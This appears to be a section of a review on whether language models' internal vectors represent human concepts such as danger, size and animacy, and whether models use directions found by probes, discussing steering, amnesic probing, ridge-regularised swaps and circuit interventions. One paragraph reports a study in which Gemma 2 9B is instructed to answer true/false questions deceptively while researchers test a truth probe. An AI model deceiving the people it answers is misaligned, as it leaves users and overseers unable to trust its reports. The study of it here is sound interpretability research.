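For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a model uses the information it encodes. Erk and Apidianaki treat a language model as a compact collection of what many people have written. They say this is "not so central" for linguists and cognitive scientists, who mainly need to know that a direction really encodes the property of interest. If the question is what writers convey about animals, a spreadsheet is good evidence. But the conclusion is then about the writers, and the model is only a convenient way to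 study them.

Grand and colleagues argue that because people keep track of which words occur together, any knowledge that can be recovered from these patterns is in effect stored in people's mental dictionary. This doesn't seem to follow. Their method recovers the knowledge by subtracting and projecting vectors, and unless people do something similar, the knowledge could be unavailable to them, just as a single cell behind the eye can't identify a tiger.

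### Information that the system uses

Ritchie and colleagues reject the "decoder's dictum", the inference that if information can be decoded from brain activity, the brain represents it. They call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because a classifier will use any difference that helps it tell two conditions apart, whether or not the brain relies on that difference. They wrote about brain scans, but much of the argument applies to language models.

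Decoding accuracy can point to the wrong region when used to find where the brain represents something. Most cells in V5, a region specialised for visual motion, respond to the direction in which things move, while fewer than half do in V1, the primary visual cortex. Yet one study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5. Similarly, the language model layer that best predicts danger ratings may not be the one that represents danger.

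Failing to decode a concept doesn't reliably show that it isn't represented, either. Recordings from single cells show that some regions of the macaque brain strongly represent the identity of a face, but researchers couldn't decode it from scans of those regions. This problem is probably less serious for language models, because a scan combines the signals of many thousands of cells, whereas a researcher can read every number in a model's vector exactly.

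Greedy readouts remain a problem even with perfect measurements. Suppose a model stores three separate numbers for each animal:

| Animal | Size | Aggression | Venom | Human danger rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cobra | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| tiger | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| cow | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| rabbit | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

The readout 1 + size + 3 × aggression + 2 × venom reproduces every danger rating, and it would also work for new animals if people judge danger this way. But the model may never add the three numbers together, in which case the probe does the adding and nothing inside the model represents danger itself. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a similar result from a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. Decoding worked because the two number systems map onto each other systematically,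 although they represent numbers differently.

The claim that a model represents a concept is stronger if the decoded information is linked to behaviour. In one study that Ritchie and colleagues describe, people judged shapes in a scanner, and the shape's category could be decoded from two parts of the visual system. The information was stronger on correct answers in only one of these parts, which suggests that only this part guided people's answers. Similarly, one could ask a model which of two animals is more dangerous and check whether the decoded order is more accurate on the questions it gets right.

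Ritchie and colleagues think that even this is not enough, because a region can carry information that only correlates with the information the brain uses. They would rather see a psychological theory that predicts behaviour from the layout of the vectors. For example, people categorise an object faster when its brain pattern lies further from the boundary between categories. Likewise, if a language model uses a danger direction, it should choose the more dangerous of two animals more confidently the further apart they lie along that direction.

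Yetman turns the requirement of use into four conditions. A state of a system represents danger if:

- it carries information about danger;
- the system can use this information, so that its behaviour can depend on the state in a way that suits what the state is about;
- using it enables behaviour related to danger that holds up when circumstances change slightly;
- the state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

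A street map of Toronto illustrates the last condition. The map carries information about both the streets and the ink the printer had available, but travellers use it only to choose a route, so it represents only the streets. Similarly, a vector that guides a model's safety advice may carry information about how often newspapers mention the animal without representing that frequency.

The four conditions are together sufficient, but Yetman takes no position on whether they are necessary, so a model that fails one may still represent the concept. To show that a model meets them, we have to change the state and check that the output changes "in *intelligible ways relating to the putative content*" of the representation, a phrase Yetman quotes from Cao. If we increase the danger reading for "rabbit", the model should start to advise caution around rabbits, not just write worse sentences.

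### Use in a static embedding

GloVe only predicts how often words occur together, but we can still change a word's vector and see how those predictions change. Moving the vector for "rabbit" towards "dangerous" and away from "safe" raises the predicted count of "rabbit" near "dangerous" relative to its count near "safe".

This does use the information, but the resulting behaviour concerns words. By Yetman's conditions, it is a reason to say that the vector represents which words "rabbit" appears with in text. To say that it represents how dangerous rabbits are, we would need behaviour related to the animals, and GloVe has none.

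*Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* distinguishes public representations, such as maps, from those inside a mind. A map gets its content from people's intentions and conventions, while a brain state gets its content from the information it carries and the job it does. A researcher who reads danger scores from GloVe uses the vectors like a map. If a travel company built a program that used the scores to warn tourists about wildlife, the program as a whole would use the information to respond to danger, although the vectors would be unchanged. Whether "the model" represents danger therefore depends partly on whether we mean the vectors alone or the whole program.

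### Being able to be wrong

Many philosophers add that it must be possible for a representation to be wrong. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a language model's vectors represent a property while the model performs a task. The vectors must carry information about the property, the model must use this information for the task, and it must be possible for a vector to misrepresent the property of some input. She presents these as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition.

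Harding includes error among her criteria because researchers often want to explain a model's failures. In one invented example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if something in the model can wrongly represent a noun as a verb. In general, a vector is wrong when it leads later layers to treat the input as having a property that the input lacks.

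GloVe's size axis places "ant" among the larger animals. That is an error if the position represents the size of ants, but it may be accurate if the position represents how people use the word. Harding defines error relative to a task, and GloVe's task is to match word co-occurrence counts, which seems to favour the reading about word use.

Whether a language model's representation is wrong is less clear-cut, because it depends on the task. Suppose a model places "hippo" near the harmless end of a danger direction because its training data included many picture books about hippos, and its output says that a tourist can safely swim beside one. The vector is wrong for giving advice but could be exactly right for continuing a picture book. Harding notes that training complicates the choice of task, because developers first train a model to predict text and then tune it with a different objective.

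Yetman rejects the requirement that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Harding's reason for it is that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure, but a correct map will reliably lead a traveller astray if she holds it upside down. And a map that shows only the highways correctly will serve a driver who never leaves them as well as a perfect map. These examples show that accuracy alone doesn't explain success. They are weaker evidence against the requirement itself, because both maps could still show a street in the wrong place, which is all it demands. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also omits the requirement, as redundant for deciding when a model's internal state counts as a belief. Its criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

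### A rating and a concept

A model could meet all these conditions and still have much less than a person's concept of danger, because a rating is one number per word. Grand and colleagues describe concepts as generalisations about the kinds of things that exist and the properties they have, and people use such knowledge in many ways that a single number can't support alone.

A new park ranger who has memorised danger scores for 34 animals can match the ratings perfectly, but she has no score for an unfamiliar snake that a visitor describes. Someone who understands danger can infer from the snake's fangs that it may be venomous. He also knows that a wasp sting is a nuisance for most people but an emergency for someone with an allergy, and that chocolate is dangerous to dogs. A single scale can't show that danger depends on who is exposed.

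Someone who understood danger better than the raters might match their ratings less well than someone who understood it less. People tend to fear sharks more than mosquitoes, though mosquitoes kill far more people, so the person with the better understanding would sometimes disagree with the raters. A high correlation with the ratings measures agreement with a common opinion.

Tests with new cases can distinguish understanding of this kind from memory. Yetman describes two that count against the idea that language models only look up stored answers. In one, a model trained on records of the board game Othello produced legal moves 99.99% of the time. When the researchers trained it on games that omitted a quarter of the possible lines of play and tested it on the full range, its moves were still legal 99.98% of the time.

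The other test gave a model the numerical codes and names of 60 colours, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. The researchers reassigned the codes so that every pairing was new but the colours kept the same positions relative to one another, and the score was 36%. When they reassigned the codes at random, the score fell to 13%. The model therefore relied on relations between colours, not only on memorised pairs, though it was wrong most of the time.

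A similar test for danger could give a model made-up scores for several dozen animals, keeping the relative distances between their real ratings, and ask it to score other animals. Success would be better evidence of structured knowledge than a correlation with published ratings, which the model may have seen. It still wouldn't test whether the model can explain why an animal is dangerous, or to whom.

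Some theories have further requirements for representing a concept. Heemskerk and Piccinini's *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* describes the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that concepts connect thoughts in a language-like form to simulations of seeing and acting. On this view, thinking of a tiger would involve something like picturing one. Grand and colleagues accept that word embeddings lack this link to seeing and acting, since the knowledge in them is "detached from, rather than grounded in" experience.

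### Ratings and free descriptions in 21 models

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, compared ratings with a richer test. They repeated two experiments, in which people had listed whatever properties or situations came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", with 21 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. Another model sorted the answers into the original studies' categories. In the first experiment, the categories were the senses and movement, emotion and internal states, social life, and word association.

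The researchers calculated what share of the answers for each word fell in each category, then correlated the models' shares with people's across words. They also asked the models to rate nouns directly on 14 scales, such as colour, emotion and morality.

| Task | Best model | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|
| list properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| list properties of 236 abstract words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
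| rate 751 nouns on 14 scales | 0.76 | 0.89 |

In the first experiment, the models gave many more word associations than people did and far fewer emotions and internal states. Larger models were reliably closer to people at rating, but not at listing properties. The models' lists resembled one another much more than they resembled people's lists.

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover these dimensions when asked about them but don't draw on them as people do when describing a word freely. Using human coders for three of the models changed the average correlation by only about 0.01, so sorting errors explain little of the gap. Another weakness is that people in the first experiment answered about German words while the models received English translations, but the second experiment gave nearly the same result.

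It is less certain that the gap reflects how the models represent the words. Developers train chat models to answer in a particular style, and a tendency to give dictionary-like answers would produce many word associations regardless of what the model's vectors contain. The ratings may also agree less well than the table suggests. If 0.89 is the correlation between two halves of the raters, the ceiling for predicting the full averages is about 0.97.

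The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to look inside two smaller models, Gemma 3 with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that breaks a model's vector down into a few active "features" from a large set, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme. The researchers had another model write ten sentences ending in each of 426 nouns from published norms, deleted the final noun, and recorded which features were active as Gemma was about to supply it. They then correlated the features that responded to several nouns of one kind with people's ratings of the 751 nouns.

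On all scales except space, quantity and time, the best feature's correlation with the ratings was between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers chose the best of many features, but luck can't account for these correlations, because even the best of 10,000 unrelated features would reach only about 0.15 on 751 nouns. However, a feature that separates concrete nouns from abstract ones could do well on several sensory scales at once. Chlapanis and colleagues found that the features also responded to words outside their themes, and describe this part of the study as exploratory.

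Some features matched people's ratings better than the models' own ratings did, particularly on sensory scales, so the models contained sensory information that they didn't fully use when asked for a rating. Strengthening a feature made the 4-billion-parameter model list more properties of the matching kind. This shows that the features can affect its output, but not how much they normally do.

### From decodable ratings to shared concepts

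If danger and wrongness can be decoded from a model's vectors, the model may share our notions of harm and value. Grand and colleagues make a broader suggestion, that embeddings could offer "a principled way for deriving an ontology of concepts" if they prove to approximate how people form categories and judge their features. The study of the moral direction in sentence embeddings concluded from its correlations that language models contain human-like biases about what is right and wrong. The reasoning behind such claims is plausible. People write about the distinctions that matter to them, so a system that learns to predict their writing has to learn those distinctions, and separately trained systems should learn much the same ones.

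The main difficulty is that people supply the anchor words or ratings that pick out the direction. Finding it shows that a human distinction can be located in the vectors, but not that the model sorts things by that distinction. The model might instead sort things by whether news reports describe them as attacking or killing people. This would match human judgments of danger for tigers, wolves and knives, but not for a frayed electric cable or an unlabelled bottle of pills. Similar results across models are not enough evidence either, since the 21 models in the property experiments shared a pattern that differed from people's. A better test would use cases such as the cable and the pills, where the human concept and its likely substitutes lead to different answers.

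## Testing whether the model uses the decoded direction

Suppose a regression has found a direction in a language model's vectors that predicts how dangerous people think animals are. If the model uses an animal's position along this direction, changing that position while the model is running should change what it writes about the animal. Researchers can make such a change, called an intervention, by adding the direction to a vector, removing it, or swapping one word's value along it for another's.

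### Adding, removing and swapping

A language model keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer uses these vectors to compute an output and adds it to them, and the model predicts the next token from the last token's final vector. An intervention changes the vectors of some tokens at one layer, and the remaining layers compute from the changed vectors.

In the earlier example, "horse" is at (3, 2), "tiger" is at (1, 4), the size axis is (2, 2) and the danger axis is (−2, 4). Dividing each axis by its length gives s = (0.71, 0.71) for size and d = (−0.45, 0.89) for danger. A word with vector x has the size score x · s and the danger score x · d.

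- To add size, we choose a distance α and compute x + αs. Researchers call this steering.
- To remove size, we compute x − (x · s)s, which gives every word a size score of zero.
- To give the horse the tiger's danger, we compute horse + (tiger · d − horse · d)d.

| Intervention on "horse" | New vector | Size score | Danger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 2) | 3.54 | 0.45 |
| add one unit of size | (3.71, 2.71) | 4.54 | 0.76 |
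| remove size | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | −0.67 |
| swap in the tiger's danger | (1.8, 4.4) | 4.38 | 3.13 |

Each intervention targets one score but changes both, because the axes are not at right angles. Their cosine is (−4 + 8) / (2.83 × 4.47) = 0.32, so a unit step in size raises danger by 0.32. Removing 3.54 units of size therefore lowers danger by 1.12, and adding 2.68 units of danger raises size by 0.85. These changes in the scores follow from the geometry of the axes, but the model's answers will change in the same way only if its later layers respond to these directions.

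If adding the danger direction to the embedding of "rabbit" makes the model advise caution around rabbits, the later layers respond to the direction, but the model may not rely on it when it processes an ordinary rabbit. If removing the direction makes the model worse at judging which animals are dangerous, the model relied on something in the removed component. A successful swap would be the most informative result. If giving "horse" the value of "tiger" along the direction made the model describe the horse as being as dangerous as a tiger, but still a horse, then the position along the direction would control the model's answers about danger within the range that real animals occupy.

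An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. The model may not use the direction, but it may also store the same information elsewhere, or it may have copied that information to later tokens at an earlier layer.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) matches the outcomes to Harding's three criteria for representation. A successful probe is evidence that the vectors carry the information, and worse performance after removing the information is evidence that the model uses it. Better performance after moving vectors towards their correct values is evidence that the vectors can be wrong. In the earlier example, raising the hippo's danger value should stop the model from calling it safe to swim with.

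### Steering words along 32 scales

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, steered words along scales for which they had human ratings. The ratings covered 360 words and came from the survey of 1,750 Americans described earlier. Twenty of the scales came from a 1958 study and 16 were new, such as free–unfree. They dropped four that were too similar to others, which left 32.

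They used Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. For each word they ran four prompts, such as "Tell me about" followed by the word, and averaged the vectors over all the tokens and prompts. They took the vectors from layer 8 of the small model and layer 40 of the large one (30% and 50% of the way through). They built an axis for each scale from ten pairs of opposites.

The words' positions along the axes correlated with the human ratings on every scale, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to over 0.8. The correlations were slightly higher in the small model. Kozlowski and Boutyline chose the layers after preliminary tests, which may have raised the correlations a little.

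Across all pairs of scales, the cosine between the two axes also closely tracked the correlation between the two sets of survey ratings. For example, people who rate a word as soft tend to rate it as kind, and the soft–hard and kind–cruel axes point in similar directions. The first three principal components of the axes accounted for over 45% of their variation in the small model and over 33% in the large one, compared with 9% if the 32 axes had been at right angles. In both the survey and the models, the first component contrasted good with bad, as in Osgood's work. The second and third matched less well until the researchers rotated each set of three components to fit the other, which improves the match partly by design.

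For the interventions, they asked the model whether it associated a word, such as "piano", more with one end of a scale or the other, such as "beautiful" or "ugly". They started its reply with "I find piano to be more" and compared the probabilities of the two adjectives as the next word. They then added another scale's axis to the vector for "piano", using a step a third of that vector's length, and measured the probabilities again. They repeated this for every word and every pair of scales, in both directions.

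Steering a word along one scale also changed the model's answers on the others, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two axes. For example, moving "piano" towards beautiful made the model more likely to call it soft. We would expect this if the model's answer about softness depended on the word's position along the soft–hard axis, because a step along beautiful–ugly changes that position in proportion to the cosine. Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results.

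In their 2025 study of the embedding table, Kozlowski and colleagues found the same pattern, with the largest spillovers averaging about 10 percentage points in the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters. They also tried whitening, a transformation that others had used to reduce spillover by making directions less correlated. Whitening lowered the average correlation between the words' positions and the human ratings by about 20%, so some of the overlap between axes seems to reflect how people judge words.

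Proportional spillover could occur even if the model responded only to whether a word is good or bad, rather than using 32 separate directions. Suppose kind–cruel had a cosine of 0.8 with the good–bad direction and soft–hard a cosine of 0.5, and the two axes shared nothing else. Their cosine with each other would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A unit step along soft–hard would move the word 0.5 towards good. If the answer about kindness depended on goodness with a strength of 0.8, it would change by 0.4, the same as the cosine. Steering along a danger axis could therefore appear to work only because danger is bad. To check this, one could remove the good–bad part of the danger axis and steer with the rest.

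The spillovers were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the small one. Steering along a scale also had about a tenth of the effect on answers about that same scale, so Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the large model resists steering, not that its axes are more independent. Another possible reason is that later tokens had already copied the relevant information from the word by layer 40, so changing its vector came too late. The researchers also measured the effects on the Llama models in percentage points, which shrink when a model is already confident. In the smaller Qwen model, for instance, many spillovers looked close to zero because the starting probabilities were near 0 or 1, and a probability that doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 changes by only one point. The cluster near zero disappeared on a logarithmic scale.

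### Whether steering only adds the meaning of the anchor words

An axis from "safe" to "dangerous" is built from the vectors of those words and others like them, so adding it to "rabbit" might do much the same as writing "dangerous rabbit" in the prompt. The model would then advise caution because the researcher had supplied the idea of danger, and its answer would not be evidence of how it processes an ordinary rabbit.

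Kozlowski and Boutyline's design rules out the simplest version of this objection. They changed only the tokens of the rated word, not the last token of the prompt, so the added vector could not directly make the model produce a particular adjective. But a language model's processing of later tokens depends on earlier ones, so the meaning of "dangerous" added to the word could still influence the answer.

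The spillover doesn't show whether the model uses the decoded direction either. People tend to describe beautiful things as kind, and a model that read "beautiful piano" would probably also lean towards "kind". If steering just added the meanings of the anchor words, the spillover would therefore still follow the human correlations between scales, as the cosines do. A useful control would be to put the adjective in the prompt without steering and compare the side effects on the other 31 scales. If the side effects were the same, the steering result would be little evidence that the model uses the direction when it isn't steered.

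The size of the step is another reason for doubt. Kozlowski and Boutyline set the step to a third of the vector's length because trials showed that this affected the answers without making them incoherent. They did not base it on how much real words differ.

The objection is therefore a good one, although the other results make it more likely than steering alone would that the model uses words' natural positions along the axes. Those positions match people's ratings, and artificially changing them alters the model's answers. One simple explanation for both results is that the model uses the natural positions. However, a model could ignore these positions even though they match the ratings, and it could respond to an added axis only because the axis contains the meaning of an adjective.

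Steering also works less consistently than an average effect suggests. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested it on Llama 2 7B with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and attitudes. On average, steering shifted answers as intended, but about a third of individual answers moved the opposite way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across question sets. Steering worked better where the individual difference vectors that made up the direction were closer to parallel, which is what PairDir measures for anchor pairs.

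Braun and colleagues also used different prompts to build seven directions for each behaviour. Cosines between directions for the same behaviour were as low as 0.07, but the directions were about equally effective. So even successful steering along a danger axis would not identify the direction the model uses, because a very different direction might work just as well.

### Removing a property

Removal adds nothing to the vector, so it avoids the problem with anchor words. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses six grammatical and other properties when it predicts words. Their procedure for each property was:

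1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses from every vector.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does better than always giving the most common label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the changed vectors and compare its accuracy with the original.

They also removed the same number of random directions, because any damage to the vectors might reduce accuracy. In the first experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it was right 94% of the time before they removed any directions. The table gives percentages for the vectors at BERT's last layer.

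| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical relation | 738 | 76 | 11 | 7 | 12 |
| part of speech, fine | 585 | 90 | 13 | 12 | 56 |
| part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92 | 32 | 62 | 90 |
| named entity | 133 | 94 | 86 | 83 | 93 |
| start of phrase | 36 | 85 | 59 | 94 | 94 |
| end of phrase | 22 | 83 | 59 | 94 | 94 |

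Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could detect quite accurately where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. They suggest that BERT uses the information at an earlier layer. When they hid the predicted word and removed the information from the middle layers instead, accuracy fell somewhat. The null result therefore applies only to the layer where they obtained it.

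Their results for parts of speech are the most convincing, because the errors are the kind we would expect if BERT had lost part-of-speech information. After this information was removed, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and", "say" in place of "of" and "final" in place of "a". It predicted a noun or verb for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before.

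The evidence about grammatical relations is much weaker. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors leaves very little, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues then gave the model the correct relation for each word and retrained its last step, but accuracy recovered only to 74%, so the procedure had also removed other information. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from removal (rank correlation 0.085), but six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

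Later work raised two doubts about amnesic probing. The first is that it can damage a model that never used the property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* applied it to a text classifier that did not use the concept, so removing the concept should have had no effect. When the concept was correlated with the classifier's main task, the procedure also removed information needed for that task, and accuracy fell. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used the concept. An animal's danger is correlated with its size, so removing danger might make a model worse at a task only because the model needed size.

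The second doubt is that the procedure removes too much. *LEACE* (2023) erases all linearly available information about a property while changing the vectors much less. In a repeat of the part-of-speech experiment, 20 rounds of the older procedure removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than guessing. The older procedure had its greatest effect at layer 6, but the effect of LEACE was concentrated in layer 11. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) also finds that LEACE, and a simpler method based on the average vector of each class, remove a property more precisely than the older procedure.

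A rating is a single number, so removing one direction from the vectors is enough to stop any linear readout from predicting it for the words used to compute that direction. A linear readout can predict the rating only if some entry of the vectors covaries with it. Let c be the list of covariances between the entries and the rating. Subtracting each vector's projection onto c makes all these covariances zero. Removing the direction found by a regression usually leaves some information behind, because the regression's weights generally point in a different direction from c. Because danger and size are correlated, removing c for danger also removes some information about size.

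### Swaps, and why the penalty matters

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested whether a direction that decodes a number well also controls the model's answers. They gave Llama 2 7B 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", so that the next digit gives the decade of birth. They then swapped people's values along the direction at layer 8, in the vector for the last token of the name. If the direction controls the answer, giving someone from the 1920s the value of someone from the 1980s should change the answer from 2 to 8.

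They compared three directions. Two came from least squares and ridge regression on the true birth years. The third came from distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until swaps along it produce the right answers, without regard to decoding. The decoding error in the table is scaled so that guessing the average year scores 1. The intervention loss is the average squared difference, in decades, between the model's answer after a swap and the correct one.

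| Method | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 |
| ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Least squares decoded birth years best, but swaps along its direction gave a loss of 13.7, the same as making no swap. Ridge regression decoded less well, but swaps along its direction roughly halved the loss. The ridge direction was 26 degrees from the one that alignment search found, and the least squares direction was 85 degrees from it.

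To see why, we can describe the words' vectors by their principal components. Because these are uncorrelated, the regression splits into a separate problem for each one. Let zⱼ be word j's position along one component and yⱼ its rating, both measured from their averages. Ridge regression chooses the weight w that minimises

Σ (w zⱼ − yⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

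Σ zⱼ(w zⱼ − yⱼ) + λw = 0

and solving for w, then dividing the top and bottom by the number of words n, gives

w = Σ zⱼyⱼ / (Σ zⱼ² + λ) = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

Least squares is the case λ = 0, where each component's weight is its covariance with the ratings divided by its variance. If a component varies very little, even a tiny covariance gives it a large weight. Some covariance is almost certain, because in a sample of n words an unrelated component will have a correlation of roughly 1/√n with the ratings by chance.

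Suppose there are 400 words and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The model uses one component, which has a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.5 with the ratings. Another is unrelated to the ratings and has a variance of only 0.0001, but a chance correlation of 0.05. With λ = 40, the weights are as follows:

| Component | Variance | Covariance with rating | Least squares weight | Ridge weight |
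|---|---|---|---|---|
| used by the model | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.244 |
| unrelated | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 5 | 0.005 |

The least squares direction points almost entirely along the second, unrelated component. It still predicts the ratings because words typically differ from the average by about 2 on the first component and only about 0.01 on the second, so the first contributes about 0.5 to a typical prediction and the second only 0.05. But a swap moves the vector along the direction itself. If two words differ by 4 on the first component, the swap changes that component by only about 0.01, and the model's answer would barely change.

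The swap would also move the second component by about 0.2, which is 20 times its usual spread. Emneby and colleagues note that, according to earlier work, unnatural values can activate parts of a model that it doesn't normally use. They reduce the risk by copying values that a real name produced, but in this example the copied value is natural only for the combination of components. A change in the answer after such a swap would be hard to interpret.

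Emneby and colleagues checked this explanation in Llama. The covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero for 3,976 of the 4,096 components. They also ran alignment search on the 100 components with the largest least squares weights and found no useful direction. The ridge regression direction largely ignored the component with the most variance (25,570), so ridge regression wasn't simply choosing the highest-variance components.

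Testing the readout on new people would have revealed the problem in Llama. When the researchers held back a fifth of the data, the least squares error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge error stayed at about 0.28. But this check doesn't always work. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, least squares decoded held-out data about ten times more accurately than ridge regression, yet interventions along the least squares direction had almost no effect.

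They recommend choosing the ridge penalty λ by the effect of interventions rather than decoding accuracy. In Llama, the intervention loss fell as λ increased, then rose again when λ became too large. This evidence is limited because it comes from a single large model, and ridge regression isn't guaranteed to find a direction that the model uses. Even the best direction gave only partial control, with a loss of 6.4, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5 decades, compared with 3.7 decades without an intervention.

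For ratings, the risk is greater when there are few words, because chance correlations are larger (about 0.17 with 34 animals). A failed swap along an unpenalised danger direction would therefore be weak evidence that the model doesn't use danger.

### Other cases in which decoding and use come apart

Even when a direction affects the model's answers, the parts of it responsible may not be the obvious ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the vectors of Gemma 2 9B. When the model was instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, removing the probe's whole direction changed 18% of its answers.

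They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the vectors into features and removed small groups of them. Removing features closely aligned with the probe's direction changed 6% of answers when the model's answer was not especially sensitive to those features, and up to 27% when it was. Removing random features changed 1%. The larger effect is not surprising, because the researchers chose those features partly for the answer's sensitivity to them. But sensitivity doesn't fully explain the result, since removing features chosen for sensitivity alone changed only 5% of answers at a matched size. The study covers one layer of one model.

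Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count black shapes, then copied the vector for a shape from a picture of two shapes into a picture of one. In the middle layers, this changed the model's count from 1 to 2, although a probe could not accurately read the count from such vectors. In the last layers, a probe was right over 90% of the time, but copying the vector changed nothing. They copied whole vectors, not positions along one direction, so the experiment doesn't identify what information caused the change. Still, the layer with the best score for danger might be a poor place to test whether the model uses danger.

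### Size, danger and animacy

Few researchers have published interventions on size, danger or animacy, and none seem to have removed or swapped a direction that predicts people's ratings of animals on any of these.

The closest work on size concerns stated measurements. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tested a model on questions such as which of two lengths is smaller. Swapping learned parts of the vectors changed the answers, with separate effects for the numbers and the units. But a model can compare 3 metres with 40 centimetres without knowing the size of any object, such as a horse. The learned parts had 1,024 dimensions in total, so the result doesn't show that a single direction from small to large has any effect.

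For animacy, *When Language Models Fall in Love* (2023) found that language models respond to whether things are alive in roughly the way people do, even in contexts that treat an object as living. Its experiments measured only behaviour, and it recommends causal interventions to find out how the models do this.

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) ran interventions of this kind on four models with up to about 4 billion parameters. They used pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing or event. They copied the signals on selected connections inside the model from the first sentence to the second and measured how far the model's preference moved towards words for people.

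In Qwen3 4B, 1.7% of the connections were enough to transfer 85% of the preference. The other three models needed between 7% and 13%. Cutting the 20 most important connections in the intact model almost eliminated the preference, while cutting random connections did not. This is good evidence that the models use information about animacy in this task. But when the researchers changed both the sentences and the possible endings, the full models still chose the right kind of ending 84% to 94% of the time, while the selected connections alone did so only 5% to 52%.

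The task is also quite different from people rating how alive something is. All the animate endings were words for people, and the information came from the verb, so the experiment tested whether a verb calls for a person rather than where "owl" or "virus" lies on a scale from non-living to living. The researchers also looked for connections only in sentence pairs that the model got right, which were 45% to 50% of the total (chance was 25%).

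The methods already described are enough to test directly whether the model uses the danger direction. A researcher could fit a ridge regression to danger ratings for weapons, weather and sports, so that neither the anchor words nor the test animals influence the direction. She could then swap the values of pairs of animals along it, such as a rabbit and a hippo, and ask the model how close a visitor should get to each. If the model uses the direction, it should recommend keeping more distance from the rabbit and less from the hippo. The change should be larger for pairs whose values are further apart, and answers about what the animals eat should stay the same.

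Swaps along random directions and along the size and good–bad directions would serve as controls. If swapping size changed the recommended distance just as much, the model might be responding to the animal's size. As with decoding, the researcher should choose the layer and penalty on one set of pairs and report the effect on another.
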